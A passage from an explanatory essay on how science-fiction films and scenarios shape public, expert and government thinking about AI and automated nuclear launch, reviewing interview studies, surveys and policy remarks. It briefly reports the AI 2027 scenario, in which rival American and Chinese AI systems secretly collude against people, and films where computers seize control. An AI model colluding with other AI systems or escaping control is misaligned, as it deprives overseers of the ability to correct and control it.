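The experiment also tested only a brief reminder of the Terminator, which most Americans already know, and did not show anyone a film. If films had frightened the whole country over thirty years, both halves of the sample would have been equally frightened and the experiment would have found no difference. The result among heavy viewers may have arisen because people who already distrust machines choose to watch films that fit their views.

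For *Envisioning AI futures*, a newer study of how people use these stories when they think about the future, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. None of the students was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it.

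Most of the students did not treat the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, while six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest typically found some truth in it but much exaggeration. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the films and became more optimistic about AI. Students in the later group relied less on films because they had used real AI systems.

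These interviews weaken one part of Young and Carpenter's argument. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, yet seven of them had referred to it earlier in the conversation. People may therefore not recognize the sources of their own fears, and the small number of Americans who named science fiction as a reason proves little. But a student who mentions *The Matrix* may only be using a familiar title to describe a worry that has another source. Vicsek and Pinter do not claim that their small sample represents Hungarians in general or people in other countries.

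Opinions about military machines also depend on what people are asked. The cross-national study *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that surveys often find opposition, while experiments in the United States suggest that support varies with the circumstances. Many of those experiments described attacks on terrorists, which may have increased support. If people's opinions change with the target, it is hard to explain them as a fixed fear learned from films.

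None of these studies asked about a computer with the power to launch nuclear weapons. The closest evidence is the British survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, in which people thought nuclear use more likely when a computer controlled it. People who had seen *Dr. Strangelove* would be expected to answer this way, but so would people who had just thought briefly about the question. To test whether the films made a difference, researchers would have to show some participants one of them and others a different film, then ask both groups about automated launch, ideally asking again some months later.

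### Warning or distraction?

Critics worry that these films direct attention to the wrong danger. Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the *New York Times* that thinking of AI as a rogue machine is dangerous, because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make". Vicsek and Pinter cite a related argument by Bory and colleagues (2025), who contrast stories about superintelligent machines at war with humanity with stories about the AI systems people actually use. They fear that the more dramatic stories take attention and money away from problems such as unfair automated decisions.

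Others value the films as warnings, which everyone can understand, of a future that people still have time to prevent. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, describes a "WarGames Effect", in which experts use a frightening film to win support for dealing with a real problem. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on two asteroid films hoped to stop people laughing at the danger of an impact.

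*WarGames* gives some support to both sides. It drew attention to a real weakness that Ware had failed to publicize by ordinary means. But while the film treats automating launch decisions as the worse mistake, its audience paid more attention to teenage hackers, perhaps because that problem was easier to act on.

In recent discussions of AI policy, people have used the films more carefully than the critics fear. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Douthat said he did not mean the ultimate Skynet scenario. He used the film to mark an extreme and asked about something more likely, much as the Budapest students did.

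In the same interview, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems make a secret bargain against people. This is the clearest sign that a story about cooperation between rival machines has reached a senior official. But when Vance considered a pause, he worried that China might not pause too. In the scenario, the race between the two countries is why both lose control. One interview answer isn't enough to tell whether he had rejected that warning or remembered a different part of the scenario.

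Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, complained in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that some earlier warnings about AI had put people off with language that recalled religion or science fiction. But he introduced his own warning with a scene from the film *Contact*, so he evidently objects more to a prophetic tone than to the use of stories.

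Specialists in nuclear weapons have borrowed from the films for years without becoming preoccupied with conscious machines, so the films probably haven't misled them. O'Brien named his reply to Lowther and McGiffin after Skynet, and Podvig compared a Soviet proposal to *Dr. Strangelove*, but both wrote about the practical details of real weapons and command systems. In work on nuclear command published in 2025 and 2026, Lin, Kimball and others mostly worry about bad data, hurried decisions and officers who trust software too much.

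Governments' promises fit the misdirection argument better, since several cover only the launch decision, which is the moment the films dramatize. The films might have made that decision seem like the whole problem. But a simpler explanation is that governments find it easier to agree on one sentence about a decision than on rules for thousands of computers. The United States, Britain and France also made a broader promise in 2022, and their officials had grown up with the same films.

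*Colossus* is a poor example of the misdirection critics describe. Its computer talks and has opinions, but the disaster comes from the instructions and powers people give it, whether or not it is conscious. The danger in *WarGames* depends even less on consciousness, since WOPR does not distinguish a game from a war. A viewer who thought carefully about either film would ask what the builders told the machine to do and why they removed the people who could have stopped it.
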